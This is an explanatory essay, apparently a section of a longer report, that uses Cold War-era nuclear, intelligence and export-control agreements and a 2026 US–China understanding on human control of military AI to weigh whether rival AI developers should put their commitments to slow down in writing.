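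Norway occupied part of Eastern Greenland's coast in 1931, and Denmark took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which sided with Denmark in *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933). The case is known for the rule that a foreign minister's reply on behalf of a country binds that country (Casebriefs, *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland (Norway v. Denmark)*).

The ruling is weaker support for unwritten promises than it appears. Ihlen had made a note of his own words, so the judges did not have to decide whose memory of the conversation was right. They also found that Denmark had a good claim to Greenland without the pledge. They could decide the case only because both countries had already accepted the court's authority.

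### Two secret texts that Congress had not seen

In August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined the British and American atomic bomb projects. Churchill read out its main terms in Parliament eleven years later (Hansard, 1954). The terms were that neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or give others information about it. The American president would decide Britain's share of any industrial benefits after the war.

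The agreement worked while the war lasted. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and in July 1945 Britain gave the required consent to using the bomb against Japan.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second document at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944, which was meant to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Hardly anyone in Washington knew about it. Roosevelt died the following April, and when a British officer raised the document in June, American officials could not find their copy. Britain sent a photocopy, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, doubted that it was genuine. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently misfiled because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had to do with naval guns or boilers.

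In 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended technical cooperation with every country, including Britain. The senators who drafted it had not seen the wartime agreements. Churchill later told Parliament that he had shown the Quebec Agreement to the Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, in January 1952 (Hansard). According to Churchill, McMahon told him, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act".

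Churchill was recalling a private conversation with a man who had since died, and he was using it to attack his political opponents. But McMahon had also said publicly that nobody disclosed the agreements to his committee. Congress might have restricted sharing anyway, because a spy scandal involving a British physicist broke while it was debating the bill.

Secrecy also kept Britain from defending its own interests. Clement Attlee, prime minister in 1946, told Parliament that the American administration had been ready to honor the agreement until the Act prevented it. His colleague Herbert Morrison argued that Britain would have broken faith by publishing a confidential text without American consent. As late as 1951, President Truman asked Churchill not to call publicly for the agreement's release. Britain stood to lose most, but it could not tell the people with the power to overturn the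 agreement that it existed. Two chief executives who hid a shared threshold from their boards would take the same risk.

Putting terms in writing did not always make them clear. In November 1945, Truman and Attlee signed a short paper promising "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. A longer memorandum applied that promise only to basic scientific research. In April 1946, Truman told Attlee that he saw no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant.

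### Agreements that lasted

Britain and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation on a different basis. Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and again in 1958, and the two governments signed a defense agreement that July. They published the agreement but kept the weapon designs and other technical information secret. They have amended or renewed it ten times, and in November 2024 they extended it indefinitely.

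The agreement's form probably helped, since it did not depend on one president's memory or on a document in one aide's files. But both sides also had more to gain by 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, which alarmed Americans. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so it had useful knowledge to offer.

The UKUSA agreement on signals intelligence shows that a written commitment can last even when it is secret. British and American code-breaking agencies signed it in March 1946, a few months before Congress cut off atomic cooperation. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. The governments did not release the founding text until 2010.

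UKUSA had several advantages over the wartime nuclear agreements. Permanent agencies ran it, so it survived changes of president and prime minister. The agencies worked together constantly and would soon have noticed if a partner stopped sharing. They also revised the detailed appendices as their work changed. No new law prevented them from cooperating, although nobody can say how Congress would have reacted if it had debated the agreement in 1946.

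CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc, operated from 1950 to 1994 without a founding treaty. Its members met in Paris, agreed by unanimous consent on written lists of restricted goods, and enforced them through their own export laws. CoCom was therefore informal between governments but binding on the companies they regulated.

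Quiet cooperation caused trouble with Congress here too. According to Lipson, the State Department tried to persuade Congress that Western Europe was helping with the embargo. Congress thought the reassurances were self-serving, and in 1951 it passed a law threatening to cut off aid to countries that shipped restricted goods.

| Arrangement | Form | Who knew the terms at first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
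| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Signed text | A small group of officials | Worked during the war, broke down in 1946, formally ended in 1948 |
| Hyde Park document, 1944 | Signed text | Almost nobody in Washington | Had little effect after Roosevelt's death |
| UKUSA, 1946 | Signed text with detailed appendices | The agencies and some officials | Still operating |
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | No treaty, but written lists and national laws | Member governments | Lasted 44 years |
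| US–UK defense agreement, 1958 | Published agreement resting on a statute | The public, except for technical secrets | Still in force |

Five famous cases cannot show which form of agreement works best, and the three agreements that lasted were all between allies facing a common enemy. The cases do suggest that an agreement can survive without publicity or without a treaty if institutions carry it out every day. Almost no one had the job of carrying out the Hyde Park document, although it was signed.

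### An understanding between rivals

China and the United States compete over AI much as the developers do, so an agreement between the two countries may be a better guide to developers' commitments than one between allies. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

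Bessent's words leave the rule unclear. In the interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human.

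The first of these rules would require a person to take part when a drone's software picked a target. The last rule alone would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Xi called more broadly for ensuring that AI "remains under human control", according to China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

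TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The diplomats probably took notes, but unless someone releases them, outsiders cannot tell whether the two presidents agreed on the same rule.

The same two countries have put narrower points in writing. In November 2024, a White House statement recorded that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). The White House statement included no inspections or penalties either, but it specified the weapons and the decision it covered. In September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents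 (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

SALT II is a more encouraging precedent for rivals. Although the Senate never ratified the treaty, the State Department announced in 1981 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan kept to this policy for years while criticizing the treaty and accusing the Soviets of violations. The United States exceeded the limits in late 1986, about a year after the treaty would have expired.

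This conditional commitment between bitter rivals lasted more than five years, though no court could enforce it. The unratified text set precise limits, and each side could use satellites to count much of what the other had built. The Shenzhen understanding has no published limits and no known way to check compliance. The same is true of the developers' September 12 promises to slow down.

### Competition law and courts

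Governments can openly make agreements that would be illegal for companies. In 1983, the oil-exporting countries in OPEC publicly restated their joint production ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day and a price of $29 a barrel. Private oil companies that agreed on the same terms could face prosecution as a cartel. AI developers that promised one another to pause would risk similar prosecution, with or without a written contract. Putting the commitment in writing therefore helps them under competition law only if a government has authorized or required it.

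Companies are also subject to courts, and a company cannot stop a customer or rival from suing it simply by refusing to recognize the court. A government usually has to consent before an international court can judge it, and governments seldom consent in advance. Guzman observes in *The Cost of Credibility* that few international agreements require outside settlement of disputes, even though such clauses raise the penalty for a breach and make compliance more likely.

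This difference generally favors writing commitments down. Lipson notes that domestic courts refuse to enforce many spoken bargains, which gives companies a reason to use written contracts that does not apply to governments. Courts can also fill gaps in a contract, while gaps in an international agreement usually remain.

Informality can also leave companies bound when they did not intend to be, because a court may find a contract where executives thought they were still negotiating. In 1984, Texaco bought Getty Oil after Getty had reached an agreement in principle with Pennzoil. A Texas jury decided that the earlier agreement was binding and awarded Pennzoil more than $10 billion from Texaco. Lipson cites an estimate that the dispute reduced the two companies' combined value by about $3 billion, most of which they regained after settling. Developers that do not want to be bound would also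 be wise to say so in writing.

A detailed contract can be useful even if nobody plans to sue. Bozovic and Hadfield (2012) interviewed people at 30 companies. Companies in stable industries relied on reputation rather than lawsuits, much as Macaulay had found in Wisconsin. Companies in fast-changing industries did too, but they invested more in formal contracts, which helped them agree on what counted as a breach. AI development is closer to the second group, though the companies in the study were dealing with business partners, not their main competitors.

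### Finding out and keeping secrets

A government that doubts another's promise can check it with satellites, intercepted messages and spies. A developer that broke into a rival's computers or paid a rival's employee to copy files would be committing a crime. Lawful observation reveals little about an unreleased model.

Even superpowers with large intelligence services hesitated to rely on promises they could not check. Lipson observes that both sides were cautious about treaties on chemical and biological weapons, partly because ordinary factories could be converted to make such weapons. AI developers have a similar problem, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. A company therefore needs its rival's permission to inspect, and the two must agree on terms, such as which systems the inspectors may enter and how much notice they must give. The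 need to settle these terms is one of the clearest reasons for developers to use a written protocol.

Governments are also better than companies at keeping agreements secret. They can classify a document and imprison an official who leaks it, which helped keep the text of the UKUSA intelligence agreement from the public for more than sixty years. Companies can do neither, so a secret arrangement between developers would probably come out sooner. This is a reason to publish the rule itself and keep only the sensitive evidence confidential.

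### Whether a partner's success is good news

Allies usually benefit when their partners grow stronger. In 1952, before Britain tested its first atomic bomb, McMahon said publicly that a successful test would add to "the free world's total deterring power" (Hansard). Few AI executives would see a rival's new model as a benefit to their own company.

In the original version of the worked game, each company cares only about its own payoff, and keeping the threshold requires a discount factor of at least 0.57. If each party also valued half of what the other earns, as close allies might, holding together would be worth 15 to each instead of 10, and racing together would be worth 6 instead of 4. Breaking away would still be worth 18, because the partner that holds alone earns nothing. The required discount factor would fall to 3/12, or 0.25.

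Now suppose that each party counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, perhaps because it fears falling behind. Holding is then worth only 5 and mutual racing 2, while breaking away is still worth 18. The patience required rises to 13/16, or about 0.81. An arrangement that restrains two allies could therefore fail between two equally patient developers.

Rival governments, like rival companies, are reluctant to open their work to each other. After his September summit with Xi, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News). A leading developer could object to a follower's inspectors for the same reason. Companies in that position need more than goodwill, so they have reason to put terms on checking and penalties in writing. But the leader has more to lose by revealing its methods, so it may refuse to sign.

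### New leaders, new owners and investors

Governments change regularly, and international law expects a new government to honor the commitments of the old one. But a new government can only honor commitments it knows about. Truman inherited the Hyde Park document, but no one could find an American copy. A new government may also reject what it inherits. After taking power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks published the secret treaties the tsar's government had made with its wartime allies, which embarrassed the other signatories.

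Companies can change leaders even faster than governments. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and appointed two interim chief executives before bringing him back within a week. A rival that had an unwritten understanding with Altman would not have known whom to contact about it. Companies also buy one another, and a new owner may not have made the same promises. A contract normally continues after a change of chief executive, and it can specify what happens after a sale. This difference favors written commitments, ideally ones that a permanent team carries out, as the agencies do under UKUSA.

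Governments answer to voters and legislatures, while a listed company has legal duties to its investors. A promise to hold back a profitable model could affect the company's share price, so hiding it could make the company's other statements to investors misleading. Directors would also want evidence that they weighed the costs and had reasons to accept them. These are both reasons to put the commitment in writing, have the board approve it, and disclose it if it matters enough to investors.

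Investors may still push companies toward weaker terms. A chief executive who fears complaints about lost revenue might prefer a vague promise, or a written one that lets the company leave whenever a rival gets ahead. SALT II shows that such a conditional commitment can last for years, but American officials could count Soviet missiles before deciding that the condition had failed.

The Quebec Agreement suggests another reason to inform investors and directors early. Congress ended atomic cooperation without knowing what the president had promised. This kind of accident is less likely now because American law has required the executive branch to report international agreements to Congress since 1972, and State Department regulations require it to put spoken agreements in writing. No equivalent law makes a chief executive report every understanding with a competitor to the board, so a company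 would have to adopt that rule itself.

### Allies that cheat and rivals that cooperate

Allied governments also break written commitments to each other, so their contrast with rival companies is easy to exaggerate. Britain broke the Quebec Agreement during the war. It had made a secret deal with France, through the physicist Hans von Halban, to share nuclear information in exchange for patent rights. When American officials found out in 1944, they objected that the deal violated the clause on sharing information with others. Britain then broke its promise to France to satisfy the United States. The written clause gave the Americans a specific term to cite in their objection, although it had not prevented the breach.

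Friendly governments also spy on one another. The United States and Israel had been signing informal intelligence accords since 1951, but Lipson notes that both sides tolerated some spying. American officials thought Israel had gone too far when it ran the navy analyst Jonathan Pollard as a paid agent inside their intelligence services. The accords had not specified what kind of spying would count as betrayal.

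CoCom had its own defections. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian arms maker sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, in breach of their countries' export rules. The sales became public in 1987, years after the first machines had arrived. Japan tightened its controls, and CoCom survived. Its members could tolerate one serious failure because they still wanted to keep the technology from the Soviet Union.

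Rival companies have more in common than the worked game assumes. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the leading developers. Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, so some competitors profit when another does well. Many business customers use models from several developers and would suffer if any of those developers caused a disaster. These customers could tell other companies about a developer's bad conduct, much as Macaulay's buyers warned one another about unreliable suppliers.

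Ties between rival companies, such as shared investors and researchers who change jobs, may make it easier to start an informal understanding and to hear rumors of a breach, but they are less useful for proving one. A researcher who changes jobs is usually still bound to keep the old employer's secrets, and an investor may have reason to protect a company it has funded. Even if two developers trusted each other about as much as Britain and the United States did in 1944, they could still need a written record of their agreement that their successors can find.
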